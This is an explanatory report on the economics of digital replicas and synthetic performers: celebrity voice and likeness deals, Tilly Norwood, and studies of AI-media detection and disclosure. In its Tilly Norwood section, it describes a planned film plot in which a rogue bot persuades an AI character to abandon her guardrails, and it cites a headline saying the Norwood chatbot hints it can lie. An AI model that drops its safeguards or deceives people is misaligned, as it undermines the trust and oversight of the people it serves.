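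Union contracts do the least for performers in microdramas. An AMPTP company that makes one now can negotiate rates under a side agreement for online productions, where not all the usual terms apply. If studios begin making microdramas on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for talks about minimum terms. If those talks fail, the union's remedy is to publish recommendations that individual performers might consider when they negotiate. An actor offered a part in a microdrama may then have little else to bargain with.

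SAG-AFTRA supports SB 1050, a California bill that would require advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, much as New York now does. Unlike a union contract, the bill would cover non-union commercials as well as union ones, but it would not require advertisers to pay actors who lose parts to synthetic performers.

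## What famous people are paid for digital copies

Union minimums matter little to famous performers, who can ask for far more. In January 2026, a deal involving the Senegalese-Italian comedian Khaby Lame was reportedly priced at $975 million. Lame has more than 160 million followers on TikTok, the most of anyone. He makes short, silent videos in which he does simple things, such as buttering a pan, with a deadpan face.

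### What Lame agreed to sell

The terms appear in a 2026 press release from Rich Sparkle Holdings, *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company*. Rich Sparkle, a small Hong Kong financial printing company with shares listed in the United States, announced that it had bought Step Distinctive Limited, which manages Lame's brand and business deals.

The $975 million was the price of a whole business, including a digital replica, and there is no public breakdown of how much was for the replica. For 36 months, a Chinese company called Anhui Xiaoheiyang Network Technology would have the exclusive right to run Lame's commercial activities worldwide, including livestream selling, his TikTok Shop and his endorsements. Lame also authorised the use of his face, voice and "behavioral models" to build a replica that could host sales broadcasts in several languages at any hour.

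Khaby Lame became famous for videos in which he doesn't speak, so his voice is a strange thing to buy. A replica that talked shoppers through a blender's features would have his face but little of the manner his audience knows.

Rich Sparkle offered the owners of Step Distinctive 75 million new shares and no cash, according to Celebrity Net Worth. The $975 million price works out to $13 a share. Techpoint Africa reports that the deal depended on an independent valuation of Step Distinctive at $900 million or more.

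Those shares would largely have been a stake in the sellers' own business. The stock market values in TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* imply that Rich Sparkle had between 12 and 15 million shares before the deal. The 75 million new shares would have given the sellers about 85% of a company made up of Lame's business and a printing firm with roughly $6 million in revenue. The $975 million was mostly an estimate of Lame's future earnings. The sellers' main gain would have been a stock market listing, which might have let them sell part of the business to the public.

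Rich Sparkle forecast that Lame's fans could generate more than $4 billion in sales a year. That is about $11 for each of his 360 million followers, a total that counts anyone who follows him on two platforms twice. The $4 billion is the value of the goods sold, so much of it would go to manufacturers and delivery companies. Scott Sutton, who runs the influencer marketing company Later, told TheWrap that the forecast lacked "tangible existing revenue streams".

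### How the deal faltered

Rich Sparkle's shares reached $150 within days of the announcement, then lost more than 90% of their value, closing at $8.52 one day in April. Fidelity, Charles Schwab and several other brokers had blocked or restricted trading in them.

The January press release had called the purchase "completed", but in a filing on 31 March Rich Sparkle acknowledged that the deal still depended on further checks and stock exchange approval. Tubefilter (2026) found no filing showing that the deal had closed. TheWrap found none showing that Lame's company had received its shares, and Lame had removed Rich Sparkle's stock ticker from his social media profiles.

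Henry Carter, an investor who often deals with companies of this size, told TheWrap he thought the whole thing was a scam. Alicia Weaver, a media agency executive, compared it to a pump-and-dump, in which insiders talk up a cheap share and then sell it to people who believed them. Neither showed that anyone had done this, and Weaver doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. The price of a company with so few shares can also swing sharply without fraud.

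At $8.52 each, the promised shares would have been worth $639 million on paper. The sellers could not have sold them for nearly that much, because there would have been at least five times as many of them as existing shares, and large brokers had restricted trading in the stock. As of those reports in April, Lame was not known to have received any money under the deal.

Edward Klaris, an intellectual property lawyer, told TheWrap that creators in Lame's position should look for guaranteed payments and minimum royalties. A guarantee also tests whether a buyer believes its own forecast. One per cent of the forecast $4 billion is $40 million a year, more than six times Rich Sparkle's revenue, so the company would have needed outside money to promise even that.

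### Caine, McConaughey and Stan Lee

ElevenLabs, whose ordinary voice library pays voice owners per character of text, opened a separate Iconic Marketplace for famous voices in November 2025. The Decoder reports that the marketplace launched with 28 voices and that rights holders must approve each commercial use in advance. A company submits a request for each project and negotiates terms directly with the rights holder, and ElevenLabs then generates the speech.

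Michael Caine, then 92, offered his voice through the marketplace when it opened. It is also available in ElevenReader, ElevenLabs' app for listening to books and other texts. The company published a statement from Caine about the deal but did not disclose a fee.

Matthew McConaughey, by contrast, invested an undisclosed sum in ElevenLabs and uses a clone of his voice for a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter, according to Particle.news' *ElevenLabs Signs McConaughey and Caine as It Launches Consent-Based Iconic Voice Marketplace*. Efosa notes in *Michael Caine's Forever Deal with the $6.6 Billion Voice Cloning Company* that McConaughey's voice is not for sale on the marketplace. The only disclosed payment therefore went from McConaughey to ElevenLabs. He may profit from the investment, since the company has become more valuable, but any investor could have made that gain without lending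 a voice.

Stan Lee, the Marvel Comics writer, died in 2018. His rights belong to Stan Lee Universe, which The Express Tribune's *Stan Lee voice and likeness brought back in ElevenLabs AI licensing deal* describes as a joint venture between Genius Brands International and POW! Entertainment. Businesses can apply to use Lee's voice through ElevenLabs' marketplace, and listeners can have it read to them in the app, where a monthly book club began with *Treasure Island*. Users can also generate pictures and videos of Lee in a comic-book style, but Particle.news reports that these are only for non-commercial use.

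| | What the deal permits | Who approves each use | Announced value | Money known to have reached the star or rights holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaby Lame | Selling and advertising with a replica for 36 months | No approval right announced | $975 million, all in shares | None by April 2026 |
| Michael Caine | Commercial projects on request, and listening in the app | Rights holder | None | No public figure |
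| Matthew McConaughey | His own newsletter | McConaughey | None | No public figure |
| Stan Lee | Commercial voice projects on request, listening in the app, and non-commercial images | Stan Lee Universe, for commercial voice projects | None | No public figure |

Celebrities and their agents have good reason to keep a price private, since the next buyer would start bargaining from it. The missing figures therefore do not mean that the fees are small.

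### What a synthetic performer cannot lend

Famous people's fees should hold up even when synthetic performers are cheap, because audiences have no memories of an invented performer. Software can produce an elderly man with a Cockney accent in seconds, but no listener will remember him from a film they saw with their father. Caine's recognition premium comes from memories like that. If cheap generators fill people's feeds with pleasant strangers, a familiar face may even stand out more.

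Caine also has a reputation to lose. When a star recommends a mattress, viewers can assume that the star would be embarrassed if it fell apart. A replica weakens that assumption, because the star may never have seen the script. Case-by-case approval slows the buyer down, but it restores some of the assumption because the star has actually agreed to the recommendation. A star therefore has a stronger case for insisting on approval than Adam Coy did, since viewers didn't need Coy to have read his avatar's disaster warnings to take them seriously.

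How much buyers will pay for a replica of a famous person is still uncertain. *AI Clones Are Coming For The Influencer Economy* (Hill, 2026) describes clones as reshaping influencer marketing, but Sutton calls them very unproven and compares their valuations to the craze for NFTs, the digital collectibles whose prices soared and then collapsed. Justin Miclat, who manages livestreamers, does not expect replicas to replace them in the short term. Some stars, including McConaughey, are using copies to extend their own work, which can be valuable to them without any buyer paying for a licence. The streamer IShowSpeed, for example, used an AI avatar to keep talking to his audience during a round-the-clock livestream.

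### When a copy appears too often

Stars who have to appear in person can make only a limited number of advertisements, which helps keep their price up. A person hosting sales broadcasts for four hours a day, five days a week, would work 3,120 hours in 36 months. A replica running around the clock could broadcast for more than 26,000 hours in the same period, in many languages at once. Rich Sparkle presented this extra capacity as one of the attractions of the deal.

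Suppose a star would earn $300,000 for one advertising campaign in a year, and each further campaign lowers the fee for all of them by $15,000 because viewers believe each recommendation a little less. These figures are invented. If the star has time to film five campaigns, each pays $240,000, for a total of $1.2 million. With a replica, the star could do ten at $165,000 each and earn $1.65 million. But if the replica did twenty, each would pay only $15,000, and the star would earn $300,000 in total. A copy can therefore raise a star's income while lowering the fee for each campaign, provided the star limits the number of campaigns.

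It therefore matters who decides when to stop. An operator that earns a commission on sales and loses its rights after three years has little reason to protect the star's reputation in the final months. Rich Sparkle planned to make Lame its controlling shareholder, so that he would share in any long-term damage. That would have helped, but Anhui Xiaoheiyang was to run the broadcasts, and the press release gives no limit on their number. Caine's arrangement lets the star approve each project, and so refuse further ones.

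### Fakes and dead stars

Stars have no chance to refuse when someone copies them without asking. In early 2026, millions of people watched a video of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting in concrete ruins, although neither actor had taken part. Someone had made it with Seedance 2.0, a generator from ByteDance, which added restrictions after Hollywood objected. *Identity Is the New Piracy. Will You Get Paid For Your Likeness?* (Cullins, 2026) reports that Loti AI, which finds fakes for famous clients, sends up to tens of thousands of takedown requests a day.

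Publicity law should stop most established advertisers from using such clones themselves, but the clones can still lower what those advertisers will pay for a real licence. Viewers who have seen a dozen fake endorsements by a star have less reason to believe the genuine one. The mattress company expected a star to bring in $400,000 of extra revenue. If $300,000 of that depended on viewers trusting the recommendation, and they came to suspect that one such video in three was fake, the extra revenue would fall by about $100,000.

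Fakes also give buyers a reason to use an official channel, where they can prove that the star agreed. Efosa notes that ElevenLabs is selling a licensed solution to a problem that its own technology helped create. Luke Arrigoni, Loti's chief executive, predicted in March 2026 that people would "make a ton of money in the next six months" from AI likenesses. His company stands to gain if they do. Royalty figures for the voice licences in the table are still not public.

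Dead stars now compete more directly with living ones. The Iconic Marketplace offers Laurence Olivier, Judy Garland and John Wayne alongside Caine, so a producer who wants a grand old British voice can ask for Olivier's instead. Death no longer removes famous people from the supply, so it can keep growing. Dead stars also have no other bookings to lose and cannot cause a new scandal, so their rights holders may accept less than a living star would. But rights holders such as Stan Lee Universe can still turn down a project, as Caine can.

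Digital copies of dead stars are weakest in endorsements, because viewers know that Laurence Olivier, for example, never used the product. The copies are better suited to narration and nostalgic advertisements, so they should push down living performers' fees more for that work than for endorsements.

Buyers who license the voices of long-dead figures may be paying mainly for the name. The Decoder reports that ElevenLabs recreated voices such as Mark Twain's and Alan Turing's from archival recordings, but historians know of no surviving recording of either man. If none exists, the buyer gets a plausible voice with a famous name attached, and a synthetic voice without the name costs almost nothing.

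### One star in many jobs

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Audiences do not accept several mediocre singers in place of one outstanding singer, and recording or broadcasting lets the outstanding one reach more people at little extra cost. Rosen's example was Elizabeth Billington, a soprano who reputedly earned at least £10,000 in the 1801 London season. She could sing only to the people in the theatre, and he asked readers to imagine what she would have earned if records had existed.

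A replica can give every buyer a different performance, with the buyer's own product and script, instead of the same one that everyone gets on a record. Replicas also weaken the protection that language gives local performers. Rich Sparkle planned to use Lame's replica in the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where each market has its own hosts.

Celebrities just below the top probably have the most to lose. In the example of the overused star, the fee for each campaign fell from $240,000 to $165,000 when the replica doubled the number of campaigns. Suppose ten other companies had been hiring less famous celebrities at $120,000 each, and three of them switch to the star at the lower price. The star's income rises from $1.2 million to $1.65 million, while the less famous celebrities' total falls from $1.2 million to $840,000. The star's share of their combined income rises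 from half to about two-thirds. Unknown performers weren't competing for those campaigns, and their fees depend more on synthetic performers.

Exclusivity limits how much extra work replicas can bring a star. A mattress company that pays for a star's face will usually want to keep it out of other mattress companies' advertisements, as Haelan wanted with its baseball players, so most of the extra work has to come from other kinds of product. Replicas can also create work for minor celebrities. A garage might pay a retired footballer $300 for a replica in a local advertisement that would not have justified the cost of a film crew.

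Narration has no such limit, because listeners don't mind hearing the same voice read two novels. Any good narrator could record *Treasure Island*, and Lee's replica now reads it to ElevenLabs' listeners. Without the clone, McConaughey's Spanish newsletter might have needed a Spanish-speaking actor, or might not have existed. Fame is attractive in jobs like these but not required, and a star's copy can take the work from people who used to make a living from it.

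There is little direct evidence yet that digital copies are concentrating income. Endorsement contracts are private, and nobody seems to have published figures on deals or fees per celebrity from before and after replicas became common. ElevenLabs reports total payouts for its ordinary library but apparently not for the Iconic Marketplace. The nearest evidence comes from the much cheaper market for faces in Chinese AI dramas, where buyers mainly want people the public already knows.

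## Whether audiences will pay to watch invented performers

Michael Caine can license his voice because millions of people already know it. Particle6, a London production company, has spent more than a year trying to make an invented person famous. In 2025 its AI division launched Tilly Norwood, the "actress" after whom the Tilly Tax is named. A studio can own a star instead of hiring one if audiences will pay to see somebody who doesn't exist. Otherwise, even unknown actors can sell something software can't, because they are real people.

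### How Particle6 makes Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actress and producer, founded Particle6 and created Tilly Norwood. One version of Norwood is a chatbot with a face. In *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, Edwards (2026) describes meeting it at a technology conference in Lisbon, where it worked out the location from a logo in the background. It also offered "a very good read of a person in their grave". The chatbot runs on a 15-page prompt that van der Velden refined over thousands of attempts, and it works on any major language model.

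Norwood's videos take more human work. For *Take the Lead*, a music video released in March 2026, van der Velden acted out the part and software turned her performance into Norwood's, a technique called performance capture. The song came from Suno, an AI music generator. Drop Media's *Particle6 AI actor Tilly Norwood stars in musical comedy video* puts the team at 18 people, including a director and a production designer. Creativepool also lists a costume designer and a "creative prompter".

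In performance capture, the studio buys the actor's work and discards the face, which is the reverse of a digital replica. Van der Velden told Broadcast that it could bring "an unknown actor like me closer to the craft". Actors might get jobs this way, but the studio would pay them for performing, and they would have no likeness to license afterwards.

### The argument over Norwood

Van der Velden maintains that Norwood creates jobs. She told CBS News in *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that her team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI. Considine (2026) reports in *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* that the team has more than 30 people, including actors and film-makers. That is good evidence of jobs at one studio, but the work Particle6 wins might have employed more people elsewhere.

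Norwood's makers have changed their account of what the character is for. Van der Velden once spoke of creating "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman", but when ABC News asked about the remark in December 2025, she said it was "absolutely not my plan". On Norwood's website, the makers now call the character "an awareness project" and ask for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

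Actors protested in the autumn of 2025, after reports that talent agencies wanted to sign Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated performer. They feared for their jobs, and SAG-AFTRA objected that the software had been trained on performers' work without their consent or payment. Publicity law gives that complaint little support unless viewers recognise a real person in Norwood's face. The union also argued that audiences did not want to watch computer-generated performers, but nobody had really tested this.

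### *Misaligned* and the roles so far

Nobody cast Tilly Norwood in a film between Norwood's launch the previous autumn and July 2026, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026), a Reuters report. In March, an acting debut was planned for later in the year, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Drops Dreadful Music Video* (2026). On 6 July, Particle6 announced that it would make the film itself.

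*Misaligned* is a comedy-drama set in the "Tillyverse", a digital world in the cloud. A rogue bot persuades Norwood's character to abandon her guardrails, and she becomes more human, more famous and ashamed that she was built out of everybody else. Considine reports that film and television professionals will work on it alongside AI specialists. The film was in early development in July, and Edwards still described it as a coming debut in late November. No release date or distributor seems to be public.

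Norwood's finished work consists mainly of a comedy sketch, an audition tape, the music video and some conference appearances. A short film, *Architectrix*, is in development. The website sells Tilly and anti-Tilly T-shirts for £15 each, so Particle6 can earn a little from people who dislike the idea.

Norwood's lack of outside roles is weak evidence about audience demand. A studio that wants an invented woman can generate one without paying Particle6, and under the union contract it would have to justify using either. Norwood's only advantage over another synthetic performer is a name people have heard. Producers also cast famous actors for their names, but so far people know Norwood's from an argument about AI rather than from a film they enjoyed.

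The music video drew 69,000 views on YouTube in its first day. Broadcast found almost all the comments there critical, though those on Norwood's Instagram page were kinder, and Futurism collected more insults from elsewhere. Neither the view count nor the comments help much in predicting how many people would buy a ticket, because the video was free to watch and people who hated it had still watched it.

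One of the chatbot's answers to Edwards was that Norwood's love interest in the film should be a real actor's "digital twin", so as not to take anyone's job. Particle6 would need a likeness licence to cast the part that way, which suggests a possible market for such licences.

### Can people tell?

Everyone who goes to see *Misaligned* will know that its star is invented. An advertiser who generates a sleeping person for a mattress commercial depends more on viewers not noticing or not caring.

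*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 172 people aged 18 to 30 could tell real faces and voices from synthetic ones. Half of the 40 faces came from Adobe Firefly, and half of the 40 voices were ElevenLabs clones. Participants judged about 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices correctly, where guessing would give 50%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) played 50 listeners a mixture of real voices, clones and voices invented with ElevenLabs. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* includes a test of invented faces made with ChatGPT.

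| What people judged | AI version taken for real | Real version taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly faces (Ivory and colleagues) | 43% | 74% |
| Invented ChatGPT faces | 80% | 62% |
| Veo 3 video (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 64% |
| Cloned voices (Ivory and colleagues) | 49% | 56% |
| Cloned voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 70% | 72% |
| Invented voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 39% | 72% |

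The results vary widely with the generator and the choice of examples. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites earlier tests of AI pictures in which accuracy ranged from about 48% to 76%. The video result comes from only six Veo clips, two of them in the style of a film, and viewers spotted those two more often than the others. In a much larger test, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers made 48,114 judgments of generated videos and were right about 60% of the time. All these people had been warned, unlike an ordinary audience, but a feature film would also give viewers two hours to look.

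In data Lavan and colleagues collected in October 2024, cloned voices passed for human far more often than invented ones. That is a weak reason to license an unknown actor's voice, because a voice doesn't have to pass for human to be trusted. In a related test, listeners rated the invented voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones, at 58 against 54 out of 100.

### Do people mind when told?

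*What's Behind the Magic?* (2025) studied a live dance performance with AI-generated visuals. Some audiences learned about the AI beforehand, and others only after filling in a survey. Those who didn't yet know rated the work's artistic merit higher, while those who knew were more likely to find the visuals random. The two groups went to different performances, which may explain some of the gap.

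The dislike seems to come more from what people believe about a picture than from the picture itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) put "AI" and "human" labels on both AI-generated and human faces, so some labels were wrong. Realistic AI faces and human faces produced the same brain responses on the three measures it reports, though people looked at the two kinds slightly differently.

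An AI label may hurt commercials less than art. Coats reports that MediaScience, a research company, tested four such labels on a video advertisement and found no decline on any measure. According to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*, the 900 American participants were no less likely to choose the brand, remember the advertisement or like it. If MediaScience split them equally between the four labels and an unlabelled version, each group had 180 people, and a comparison of two groups that size would miss a fall in brand choice from 50% to 40% about half the time.

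The essay *Dream machine* (2026) argues that audiences object to deception, not AI. Its examples include *Watch the Skies*, a Swedish film whose makers advertised its AI dubbing. If that is right, an openly invented star like Norwood has an advantage over a synthetic performer who passes for a human actor. But people can only resent a deception they discover, and advertisers do well with AI pictures that pass as human-made.

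### Do people click, watch or buy less?

The largest study of advertising covers more than 16 billion ad views. Netzer (2026), in *AI in Disguise*, describes how the researchers picked out 4,633 "sibling ads", AI-generated and human-made pictures that the same advertisers had run under the same conditions, so the results can't be explained by better advertisers using AI more. On average the two kinds drew similar numbers of clicks, according to the working paper, *AI in disguise*, and the AI pictures cost far less to make. The AI pictures that looked human-made did better than the human-made ones. The Technical University of Munich, where some of the researchers work, reports that people thought about 59% of the AI ads might be human-made, and that prominent faces made them think so.

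According to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, the data come from one month in the second half of 2023, when far fewer people were used to looking for AI pictures.

NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) describes a study by Hyesoo Lee and colleagues of advertisements designed by human experts, modified by AI, or made from scratch by AI. In a field test on Google's advertising network, the ads AI made from scratch drew 19% more clicks than the human designs, according to The Decoder, but telling people about the AI cut clicks by 31%. If that cut applies to the same ads, they would draw 119 clicks without a label and about 82 with one for every 100 drawn by human designs.

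Virtual influencers, invented characters who promote products on social media, show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment on more than 1.8 million people. More human-like characters drew more engagement, but disclosing that a character was AI reduced clicks and the number of people who watched for three seconds, particularly for the most realistic characters.

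The evidence on buying is less favourable to invented people than the evidence on clicks. In *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising*, 120 people saw a supplement recommended by a human or a virtual influencer. Their intention to buy was 0.70 points lower for the virtual one on the study's rating scale, with a plausible range from 0.35 to 1.04. Health supplements are a hard test because a virtual influencer can't have taken one. A replica of a real person can't either, though that person can. Peruta (2026), in *Research*, reports that AI advertisements did worse in a study of 3,000 American consumers, even when people couldn't tell them from human-made ones. That conflicts with the click data, perhaps because an advertisement can attract attention without persuading anybody.

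Reliable audience figures for entertainment are scarce. Chinese producers would be unlikely to release so many AI microdramas if nobody watched them. The microdrama app Hongguo guarantees producers three times as much for a series with real actors as for an AI one, but this probably doesn't show how much viewers prefer real actors, because in both cases the guarantee covers roughly half of what the series costs to make. In music, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-made country act, topped a Billboard chart of country downloads in November 2025, but so few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales can be enough to top the chart.

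### How an invented star could earn a premium

Audiences pay for invented characters. Mickey Mouse has had several voice actors, and Disney has kept the character and its income throughout. Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer, began in 2007 as software built from recordings of the actress Saki Fujita. Fans buy tickets to concerts where Miku appears as a projection. Crypton Future Media, the company that released the software, owns the character.

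Neither character passes for a human being, so their success is only partial evidence that audiences would pay to watch Norwood. Both also had years of cartoons or songs behind them. Audiences could get to know a synthetic performer in the same way over several films, and its owner would then collect a recognition premium.

This gives even a mattress company a reason to prefer an invented performer. Suppose the same performer appears in its adverts for three years, and viewers' familiarity adds $40,000 of revenue in each of the last two. An actor on one-year licences who negotiated half of that gain would receive an extra $20,000 at each renewal. With an invented performer, the company would keep the whole $80,000. It could get the same result by asking an unknown actor for a three-year licence at the start, and plenty would agree.

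Invented stars have less legal protection against imitation than real ones. Norwood has no right of publicity because she isn't a person, and American copyright doesn't protect images that AI made without enough human authorship. A film made with performance capture and a human crew has better protection than a face generated from a prompt, and an owner can also register the name as a trademark. But a rival could probably still invent a very similar actress.

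### Whether labels would help real people

If the 31% drop that Lee and colleagues found carried over to sales, a label would help actors considerably. The mattress company expected $100,000 of revenue from its video with a synthetic performer, so the label would cost it $31,000. Filming the unknown actor would cost only about $19,000 more than using a synthetic performer, so the company would do better to hire the actor if a label would cut sales by more than about 19%. If MediaScience is right and the label has no effect on sales, it would not help the actor.

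Some advertisers might ignore the rule because New York's penalty for a first violation is $1,000, much less than the $31,000. Resemble AI's study of Meta advertisements found a disclosure in only 2 of the 3,379 files it flagged as AI. Most of those files predate New York's law or fall outside it, but the result suggests that few advertisers label AI content voluntarily.

Labels would also help filmed actors more reliably than people who license replicas. A platform that labels all AI-made video would label a replica even where New York's law exempts it, and viewers who avoid AI would then avoid replicas as well as invented performers. A famous person's replica might still attract viewers because they know who it is, but an unknown actor's probably wouldn't.

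### Whether the dislike fades

No published experiment seems to have followed the same audience for long enough to see whether it gets used to synthetic performers. Dislike may fade as the novelty wears off, but interest may fade too. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which personalised AI video advertisements drew more clicks, but the researchers could not rule out that people clicked because the technology was new.

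The hostility to Norwood is also a poor guide to how people will treat ordinary synthetic performers, because Norwood's critics are objecting to a public claim that software can be an actress. Nobody is likely to protest about a synthetic background passenger in an airline commercial, and viewers who have seen many such passengers may stop reading the labels.

Real performers could lose some of their appeal even if the dislike lasts, because viewers may begin to doubt them too. Lavan and colleagues' listeners judged 81% of real voices to be human when the recordings were mixed with invented voices, but only 62% when the same recordings were mixed with clones. In the video test, people recognised real landscapes as real less than half the time. An advertiser who pays for a real actor gets no benefit from viewers who assume the actor is generated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure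 Shapes Face Evaluation* therefore makes a case for labelling human-made pictures as well as AI ones. Studio footage of an actor could carry such a label, but a licensed replica could not.
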